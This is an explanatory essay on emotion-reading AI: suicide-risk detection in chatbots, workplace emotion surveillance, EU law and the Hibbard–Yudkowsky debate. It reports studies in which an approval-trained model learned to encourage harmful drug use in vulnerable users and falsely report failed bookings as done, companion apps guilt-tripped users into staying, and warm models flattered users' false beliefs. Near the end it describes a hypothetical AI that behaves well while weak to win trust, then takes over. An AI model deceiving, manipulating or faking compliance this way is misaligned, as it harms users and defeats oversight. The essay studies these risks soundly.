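Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I lost my job today. Which bridges in the city are the highest?" The writer may want to photograph them, or may be thinking of jumping.

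In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who ask a chatbot about high bridges, 100 are considering suicide. Thirty of those 100 also mention that they have just lost a job, as do 99 of the other 9,900. Of the 129 people who mention a lost job, 30 are considering suicide, or 23%, compared with 1% of the whole group. Most of the 129 are safe, but the risk is far too high for the chatbot to treat their message as a geography question.

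A chatbot with a keyword rule looks for phrases such as "kill myself", finds none and lists the bridges. Its designers could add "bridge" to the rule, but the rule would flag all 10,000 people. They could require both "bridge" and "lost my job", which would catch these 30 people but miss a man who writes that his boss let him go.

A system that infers distress can cope with the man's wording, but it still has only a probability that he is distressed. It might refuse to answer, which would baffle the photographer and leave a person in danger without support. It might also express sympathy and then give the list of bridges to someone in danger.

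Another system says it is sorry about the job and asks whether the user is thinking about suicide. If the question does 50 times as much good when it is needed as harm when it isn't, the threshold for asking is again about 2%, and the risk among people who send this message is far higher. If 20 of the 30 people in danger say yes, the system no longer has to guess about them. The other ten say no, and it has to decide whether to believe them. If a needless police visit does half as much harm as a necessary one does good, the threshold for calling the police is 33%, so the message alone would not justify a call.

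Asking doesn't fully replace reading people, because this system had to notice something before it asked. Someone who asks about high bridges without mentioning a job has only a 0.7% chance of being in danger, which is below the threshold, and people who kept getting the question for no reason would learn to ignore it. Asking makes the reading much easier, because it is acceptable for the system to be wrong three times out of four. But 70 of the 100 people in danger never mentioned a job, so a system that relied on that clue would miss them. Showing everyone who asks about high bridges a short line about where to find support might reach a few of them.

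Chatbots can probably handle the questions in a risk assessment, at least under supervision. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, a GPT-4o chatbot completed full assessments most of the time, while a second program monitored the conversation for danger.

### What chatbots notice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives these estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of a crisis, with some overlap between the groups.

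| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implied ones. The shares are small, but 0.15% of ChatGPT's users came to about 1.2 million people a week, a figure cited in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026).

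Signs this rare are hard to detect without many false alarms, as are liars at a checkpoint. In a million messages, about 500 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that caught 450 of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI accepts this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The trade-off seems reasonable when a flag leads to a gentler or more careful reply, but not when it leads to a call to the police.

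OpenAI also reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the models' answers in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI itself defined which answers were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outsiders who tested newer models in 2026 agree that the models handle open statements of suicidal intent better than hints. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but missed signs of eating disorders, which users can present as discipline or fitness. A request for help planning a 500-calorie daily diet, for example, contains no sad words. Mpathic sells advice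 to the leading AI companies, so it has an interest in finding problems.

Transluce, a nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent.

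Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, examined how risk builds over a conversation. They wrote 12 sets of five user messages. Eight sets moved from vague distress to acute danger of suicide, four openly and four through hints, denials and farewell-like remarks. The other four described severe distress without suicidal thoughts. Experts decided in advance how soon a chatbot should direct each user to real-world help. In July and August 2026, the researchers gave the messages to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

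When the messages arrived one at a time, as in an ordinary conversation, the chatbots gave suitable help in time in 12 of 24 cases. When the researchers put all the messages so far into one fresh prompt and told the chatbots to consider everything, they gave suitable help in time in 21 of 24. The chatbots could evidently act on the clues when they were presented together, but often failed to during a conversation. The cause is unclear because the two formats differ in several ways. Most of the gap came from Doubao and some from Gemini, while ChatGPT did no worse in ordinary conversation.

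In the message sets without suicidal thoughts, 18% of the chatbots' replies in ordinary conversation wrongly raised suicide or self-harm, and 10% urged immediate emergency help. Putting the messages into one prompt slightly increased these false alarms. Someone can be in severe distress without being suicidal, so a chatbot that recognizes sadness perfectly still has to work out whether the person is in danger.

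Four sets of each kind is a very small sample. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got an answer to it.

### From noticing to responding

In those ordinary conversations, the chatbots recognised possible suicide risk in 71% of the replies where they should have. They asked about it directly in 56% of the replies where they should have asked. A system can therefore detect risk and still respond badly, which is why the VERA-MH test gives separate marks for detecting risk, asking about it and guiding the user to human help.

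In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how models reply when they are told what a message contains and don't have to detect it themselves. They gave eight models social media posts from three collections of suicidal and self-harm disclosures. Each model replied to each post under four conditions: the post alone, the post with labels describing its content (such as "burdensomeness" or "self-harm"), the post with a protocol developed by clinicians, and the post with both. An AI judge checked the replies for 29 possible faults, including ignoring the disclosure and giving inaccurate information.

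On the Reddit posts, the labels significantly increased the share of faulty replies for four of the eight models and significantly reduced it for none. With the labels, Llama-3.1-8B refused to engage with 1.2% of posts, down from 12.9%, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Models that had been told about the danger engaged more readily but sometimes suggested irrelevant sources of help or needless escalation.

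The clinicians' protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons, even without the labels. With both the protocol and the labels, no model had faults in more than 6.6% of its replies on any collection. Some of the protocol's gain may come from its overlap with the scoring, because a model that follows instructions to acknowledge distress won't be marked down for ignoring it. Still, instructions on how to respond helped these models much more than labels indicating that someone was suicidal.

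This is good evidence for fixed rules, although the protocol still depends partly on the user's state. It sets out different responses for a crisis, elevated concern and ordinary distress.

A reply can also fail after the user has spoken openly. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, although good clinical practice is to keep them talking. Transluce found replies that urged the user to seek support but also supplied a farewell note.

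Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. If the allegations are true, better detection of hidden despair would not have been enough, because he had already told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts.

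Companies can also add safeguards outside the model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares models in consumer apps with models reached through an API, which developers use to build their own products. The apps directly answered questions that clinicians rated as very high risk 4.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% through the API. Extra safeguards in the apps probably explain much of the gap, though Gemini did not follow the general pattern. A filter can block such questions without estimating how the user feels. The bridge question is harder to filter because its danger depends entirely on who is asking. Blocking a question also doesn't help someone who needs to talk.

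Handing a conversation over to someone else usually depends on detection too. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) says OpenAI decided to route some conversations to slower reasoning models when it detects acute distress. If the detector misses the distress, nothing triggers the handover. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

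### Comfort in place of correction

A model can also detect a feeling correctly but respond to it in a way that makes the answer worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style, with more expressions of empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten answers and compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

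The warm models had error rates 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and it was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract can only describe particular models and conditions. In the researchers' illustration, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently says that it's a sphere, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees that it's flat.

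Nearly all the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so their errors did not come simply from a loss of general ability. The researchers also trained three of the models on a cold, blunt version of the same conversations, and the cold versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The change to a warmer tone therefore seems responsible, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways too.

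The user had said outright that they were sad, so the warm models didn't have to work it out. They responded by avoiding disagreement, as people often do with a struggling friend. That may do little harm when the subject is the shape of the Earth, but a frightened patient who believes she can safely stop her tablets needs someone to contradict her. In Laine Perfas (2026), *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, the psychologist Anat Perry similarly says that friends sometimes have to tell us that we did something wrong and should apologise.

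A reply can be both warm and accurate. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model acknowledges that he is scared and says clearly that no aircraft can do this. Adding the "loving" vector to Claude had pushed it towards the opposite kind of answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that instructing two models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be warm. Cheung and Yang (2026) ask in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* whether warm models become less safe because of warmth itself or because of how researchers build the training data. If the data are the cause, developers could include many examples of kind answers that disagree with a distressed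 person.

### Drivers

In a car, the most important states to detect are sleepiness, distraction and drunkenness, none of which is an emotion. A camera near the steering wheel can measure how long the driver's eyelids stay shut and how long he looks away from the road. A driver with his eyes closed can't see the road whatever he feels, so the dispute over what a scowl means hardly matters here.

Asking drivers whether they are fit to drive works badly, because one who is falling asleep may not realise it and a drunk one may believe he is fine. Any system that deals with confused people has the same problem, since the condition it needs to detect also makes their answers unreliable. For alcohol, a breath test is better than a question or a camera, because outward signs such as slurred speech can also come from illness. An angry driver may be dangerous too, but automatic braking can prevent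 some collisions without detecting his anger.

Even a monitor that is wrong only 1% of the time will sound a false alarm about every 100 minutes if it checks an alert driver once a minute, and many drivers would eventually switch it off. Stopping on a motorway is much riskier than sounding an alarm, so the car needs stronger evidence before stopping. It can get some by sounding the alarm and checking whether the driver looks up.

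### Robots that touch people

A robot that touches people can be fairly safe by default if it moves slowly, limits its force and stops when it meets resistance. Those rules prevent crushed fingers, but someone who is too polite or too frightened to resist may still feel pain or fear. Most patients, though, can say "stop", press a button or say whether something hurts when asked.

Some people can do none of these things, for example after a severe stroke or in advanced dementia. A nurse who lifts such a patient watches for a tightened face, a moan or a stiffening body. Asking the patient questions can't replace this, so either the robot must detect the same signs or a carer must be in the room. Emotion software built for other purposes may not help. The robot software that Costea and colleagues designed had only positive labels, so it could not represent discomfort.

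The robot's reading of a patient's emotions can be crude if its only response is to pause an exercise, because a needless pause wastes only a few seconds. But stopping halfway through a lift from bed to chair could leave a frightened patient hanging in the air, so the robot should check for distress before it starts the lift and call a carer if it detects any.

The table sets out what a system has to detect in each of these settings.

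| Setting | What the system must read | How accurately | What can stand in for reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, user states suicidal intent | The user's words | With very few misses | Filters can block dangerous answers, but the user also needs a clinicians' protocol or a person |
| Chatbot, risk only implied | The whole conversation, including how a request fits what came before | Roughly, if it only asks; very accurately, if it calls the police | Support information shown to everyone, which helps only in part |
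| Chatbot, distressed user with a false belief | The belief as well as the distress | Well enough to spot the error | A rule that facts stay the same however the user feels |
| Car, sleepy or distracted driver | Eyelids and gaze | With few false alarms, or drivers will switch it off | Automatic braking, in part |
| Car, drunk driver | Alcohol level | Well enough to justify refusing to start | A breath test, with no reading of face or voice |
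| Robot handling someone who can communicate | Resistance and requests to stop | Roughly, if it can safely pause | Low speed and force, a button, a question |
| Robot handling someone who can't communicate | Pain and fear in the face, voice and body | With very few misses | A carer in the room |

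## What harm comes from reading people well, or badly?

Better accuracy reduces the harm from misreading people, but it can also make it easier for someone to use a correct reading against them. For example, a program might mark a call-centre agent as bored because a cold has flattened her voice. A more accurate program would avoid that mistake, but it could also show her manager that she is frightened of losing her job, just before they discuss her pay.

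### Scoring feelings at work

Ellen Cushing investigated workplace products that monitor emotion in *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* (The Atlantic, 2026), which is summarised in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. During a meeting with her boss, she tried the program MorphCast, which classified her facial expressions as mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents. Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot, "Patty", that rates how friendly employees are to customers. The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness. Other companies sell tools that score the mood of workplace messages or the emotions of job applicants.

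Some of these claims are much bolder than others. Friendliness is about how someone comes across, so customers' impressions are the right measure of it, and a program could in principle learn to match them. Nervousness is a feeling, and although a chair can detect a fast pulse, the cause might be climbing stairs, coffee or good news. Cushing could at least compare MorphCast's result with her own memory of the meeting. Many workers may be unable to do this, since employers might not have to tell them about the software, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*.

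When an AI system misreads a worker, the worker usually suffers the consequences. The American Civil Liberties Union has alleged that Intuit and the screening company HireVue denied a deaf employee a promotion, and that the rejection email included advice to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In a study by Lauren Rhue, commercial services rated Black basketball players as angrier than white players who smiled as much. Rhue warns in Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* against letting software decide that someone has a threatening demeanour.

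Software can also repeat one mistake across many employers. Suppose five employers each use a different human interviewer who misjudges 20% of good candidates, and the interviewers' mistakes are unrelated. A good candidate has about a 0.03% chance of being unfairly rejected by all five. If all five employers instead use the same program, and it misreads the same 20% of faces every time, her chance rises to 20%.

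Workers may respond to emotion-reading software by faking the feelings their employers want. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers, who saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers concluded that it may enforce emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings a job demands. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is. Cushing worries that if the software worked, employees would have a second job, "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". They would have the same reason to act cheerful if it didn't work but their managers believed it.

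### Learning whom to manipulate

A system that reads people accurately becomes dangerous when it has an incentive to influence them. Developers can create that incentive by accident if they train a chatbot on users' approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on user ratings can teach it to manipulate or deceive. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They repeatedly trained the model on these ratings and collected new ones. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. When every simulated user rewarded bad answers, the model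 learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to say that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes contained hints that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while notes on the others suggested independence. The model learned to encourage the gameable users' harmful plans and give the others proper advice. It still did so when the notes did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

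A calculation of expected reward shows why such a small group matters. It is similar to the calculation of when to ask a user about suicide, but it counts approval instead of benefit to the user. Suppose encouraging a bad plan gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from any other user. Encouraging the plan then increases the expected reward whenever the user is more likely than not to be gameable.

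In an invented group of 10,000 users, 200 are gameable. A vague cue that appears in 60% of the gameable users and 5% of the rest picks out 120 gameable users and 490 others. Only 20% of the people with the cue are gameable, so the system earns more approval by being honest with everyone. A sharper cue that appears in 90% of the gameable users and 0.5% of the rest picks out 180 gameable users and 49 others. Now 79% of the people with the cue are gameable, so the system earns more approval by manipulating all of them, which it had no reason to do when it read people badly.

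Standard safety measures helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, sometimes as much as 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the version that targeted 2% of users, perhaps because it behaved well with almost everyone.

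No real people took part, and the notes made the vulnerable users easier to spot than they might be in an ordinary chat. The cues were also written descriptions of character traits, not faces, voices or passing moods. The experiment therefore shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does in commercial products. The researchers reply that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough, which seems plausible. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could also build up its own notes.

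### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies to the farewell from each app and looked for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, pressing them to answer or hinting that they would miss something.

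They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. Only the companions' side of these exchanges was real, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

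An audit can show what the apps' replies contained but not why. A company may have designed a clingy companion to keep users online, or a language model may have learned to write this way from romantic fiction. De Freitas and colleagues favour the first explanation. The absence of clingy replies from Flourish fits it, though one app is weak evidence.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random. The table shows how much participants wrote afterwards and how long they stayed, on average.

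| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The researchers put the largest effect at 14 times the neutral reply, although the average time rose only about sixfold. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and many were polite.

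These participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so guilt may matter more to someone who has confided in a companion for a year. In another experiment, "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, but both are too short to test this.

Customers may not turn against an app for using the most effective tactic, "One more thing". Another 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated it. The pleading reply and the one with the grabbed arm made readers more inclined to quit the app and warn others. "One more thing" did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

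None of this required a system to infer feelings. Jessie's reply depended only on the participant's experimental group and farewell. A companion that could tell who was curious, lonely or annoyed might choose its reply more effectively, but these experiments did not test such a companion.

### Persuasion without reading feelings

The best recent experiments suggest a simpler explanation for AI's persuasiveness than finding each person's emotional weak spot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a language model, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they had talked to.

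The table gives each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

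The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants were poor at noticing a partner's false claims.

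Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether reading emotion helped. They never removed the AI's information about the other person's feelings or measured how well the models inferred those feelings. Indirect evidence suggests that emotional skill wasn't the main cause. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Limiting the models also lowered participants' ratings of their arguments more than it lowered participants' feeling of being understood. But that feeling did fall, so empathy could still have played a smaller role.

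In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic, but people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about whoever persuaded them more highly.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A brief change of mind might still be enough for a campaign if it comes just before a vote. These results also mean that a ban on reading emotions would not cover a powerful form of persuasion.

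### If the readings were perfect

Most criticism of emotion recognition concerns its mistakes. *Emotional Privacy* (2026), a doctoral dissertation by Leiden University researcher Alexandra Prégent, instead examines how highly accurate systems would affect people's lives.

РБК-Украина's *Эмоциональный контроль на работе и в жизни*, a Ukrainian news report on her research, describes one of her scenarios. A surgeon arrives for a difficult operation, and the hospital removes him from duty because a system detects that he is emotionally unstable. He is going through a painful divorce and worried about his child, but he had deliberately kept those troubles out of his work. Now he has to explain his private life to his employer.

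The system in this story has detected only distress, and the hospital has assumed that distress will make the surgeon operate badly, so part of the harm still comes from a bad prediction. The hospital could answer that patients deserve protection from a distracted surgeon, but a test of his concentration or steadiness would address that concern more directly and wouldn't reveal the divorce. Even if the prediction were right, he would still lose privacy, because he could no longer choose whether to be a worried father or only a surgeon at work.

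According to Leiden University (2026), Prégent thinks emotional privacy protects the social space in which people decide how to present themselves and relate to others. If an exhausted nurse speaks kindly to a patient, a screen that accurately displayed her irritation would spoil something she was doing well. An official's apology after a disaster could suffer in the same way if people judged it by a machine's measurement of his grief rather than by his words and actions.

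Prégent (2026) concludes in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* that accuracy does not by itself justify using emotion recognition systems and can sometimes be a reason to restrict them. She wants regulators to protect people's freedom to decide what they express. But people also use this freedom to deceive, and someone might reasonably want to know that a charming new partner feels only contempt. They can still investigate a suspicion by watching how the partner behaves, talking to friends or waiting, without making everyone's feelings visible to everyone else.

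### What European law covers

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as faces, voices or heartbeats. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that only detects whether a driver is sleepy falls outside the definition.

The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as Biometric Update's *EPIC* explains. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and says they do not allow an employer to use emotion recognition to detect burnout. It also says the ban covers emotion inferred from the way someone types but not from written text alone, because the content of a text isn't biometric data. After the ban, MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the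 San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Decoder.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Organisations that use it must also inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses against crime. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

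Police use is in the high-risk category too, though the European Parliament had proposed banning it. In *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, Bouchagiar argues for an unconditional ban and a new right to "opacity", which would keep the state out of people's unconscious emotions. He doubts that classifying inferred emotions as sensitive data would be enough, because the authorities could still claim a public-interest exception. His concern has a practical basis, because unreliable lie detectors have been tested at European borders.

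The definition leaves a large gap, because the rules on emotion recognition would not cover systems that work entirely through text, such as Williams and colleagues' chatbot and the companions that begged users to stay. The Act separately prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone in a chat for another 80 seconds would hardly meet that test on its own, but making them dependent for years might.

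Regulators also have to decide how broadly to apply the workplace ban. The Dutch data protection authority asked for comments, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, urged it to allow no exceptions or only very narrow ones. The group argued mainly that no scientific evidence shows these systems work, an argument that will weaken if they improve. The Act's preamble also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, which better software would not remove. Tweakers' *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens zoekt ervaringen met AI die emoties herkent* reports that the Dutch authority has asked people to describe their experiences with the technology for one of its half-yearly reports on AI risks.

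### Uses that may be worth the risk

Some systems mainly help the person who uses them. The Autism Glass Project developed a wearable device that helps children recognise other people's emotions. Despite her concerns, Prégent thinks emotion recognition could help people who find emotions hard to read and could improve the early detection of neurological disorders. In these cases, the child or patient benefits, and an employer need not see the result. The wearable device also reads the people around the child, but the risk to them is small if it keeps no recordings.

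Workplace uses are harder to defend. In the IBM article *The workplace learns to feel*, Brodsky interviews Aniket Bera of Purdue University, whose team builds systems to detect slumped posture or wandering eyes. Bera suggests such a tool could warn a manager about exhaustion across several teams before burnout spreads. The manager might respond with help, but might also judge someone unfit for promotion. Sending the warning only to the employee would keep much of the benefit and remove most of that danger.

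Supporters propose safeguards. Bera wants systems that outsiders can audit and that can explain their conclusions, and he warns about misreading people from other cultures or with neurological differences. Magy Seif El-Nasr of the University of California, Santa Cruz, wants developers to involve social scientists and study users first. These measures would help with misreading but do less about the harm from accurate reading, since a correct, well-explained report that an employee is miserable still gives the manager power over her. That problem calls for limits on who sees the result and a right to refuse without penalty.

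A right to refuse is hardest to guarantee where people most need help. The Japanese company NEC plans a system for evacuation shelters that estimates survivors' fatigue, tension and relief from their faces, voices and involuntary reactions, then suggests questions for volunteers to ask. The case for such a tool is strong, because survivors often can't put their discomfort into words and volunteers may have little training. But Biometric Update's *NEC wants AI to assess disaster survivors' distress* notes that NEC's announcement gives no accuracy figures and mentions consent only for profile data, such as a person's usual health, and not for the video and audio analysis. Even if asked for consent, survivors who depend on the shelter's staff may feel unable to refuse.

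The system could also misread a sick person as calm and leave them without care. The shelter could limit that risk by letting the system add people to a nurse's list but never remove them.

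## Would an AI that understands human feelings care about them?

A system that could tell exactly which survivors in a shelter were suffering would still need a reason to help them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using emotion recognition to give machines that reason. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected controlling intelligent machines with laws, such as the three Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. Laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried that a super-intelligent machine might look for loopholes in the ones that governed it. He wanted machines to have emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

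Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values. These machines would learn to repeat behaviour that made people happy and avoid behaviour that made them unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards.

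Hibbard warned that a machine built to maximise *average* happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and he thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. He suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and gives the most attention to the one who needs it.

### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, thought that designing an AI to be rewarded for happy faces and voices would be fatal. In an email that Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered, Yudkowsky said the AI could satisfy that reward with a drug or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He said the design would seem to work until the AI could make the mannequins.

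Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would develop a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and drug addiction counts as unhappiness. As an example, he said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his own model of the world never gave him a reason to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

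The example works because Hibbard cares about his wife, and he can tell from her voice how she is. His 2001 machine would be rewarded by the sound itself. If Hibbard had cared only about the sound, the tape recording would have been a sensible idea.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky cited the proposal as a warning in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligence with these values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do and "will certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

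Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart, and added that an ordinary neural network could too. But he doubted that the machine would count only the human face as an example of what it was supposed to produce. A program can tell two pictures apart just by comparing them, but it needs a rule to decide which of them counts as a smile, and many rules fit the same training examples.

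Four squares that can each be black or white make 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules for sorting those pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, the other six can still go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with every label. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Magical Categories* about pictures of 256 by 256 squares, for which the numbers are vastly larger. A learning program must therefore favour some rules over others from the start, and those may not be the rules the trainer would favour.

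Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story whose source he has never found. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. More computing power would not have helped, because nothing in the photographs showed which difference mattered. Yudkowsky adds that people would have thought the network just as stupid if the army had wanted it to detect cloudy days and it had detected tanks instead.

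In his next email, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people largely agree about how to classify things, which is how they understand one another. A sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the same classifications, including that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

Hibbard's argument is stronger for ordinary cases. Language models have learned many human concepts from text, and a current model could easily explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person. The difficulty remains where people have not yet agreed. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became a national controversy. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody who labelled them would have had to consider the question. A very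 powerful system could create many more situations that nobody has had to judge.

Yudkowsky's most important objection applies even if the system identifies smiles exactly as Hibbard would. He imagines a system that pleases people while it is weak, because it has no other way to get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. In the comments on his essay, one reader added that the smiles of a few programmers would be trivial compared with what the system could produce later, so its main motive for behaving well early on would be to win their trust. Another reader found smiley faces an implausible example and suggested that the system might instead drug the water to make everyone deeply content.

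### Help, flattery or a drug

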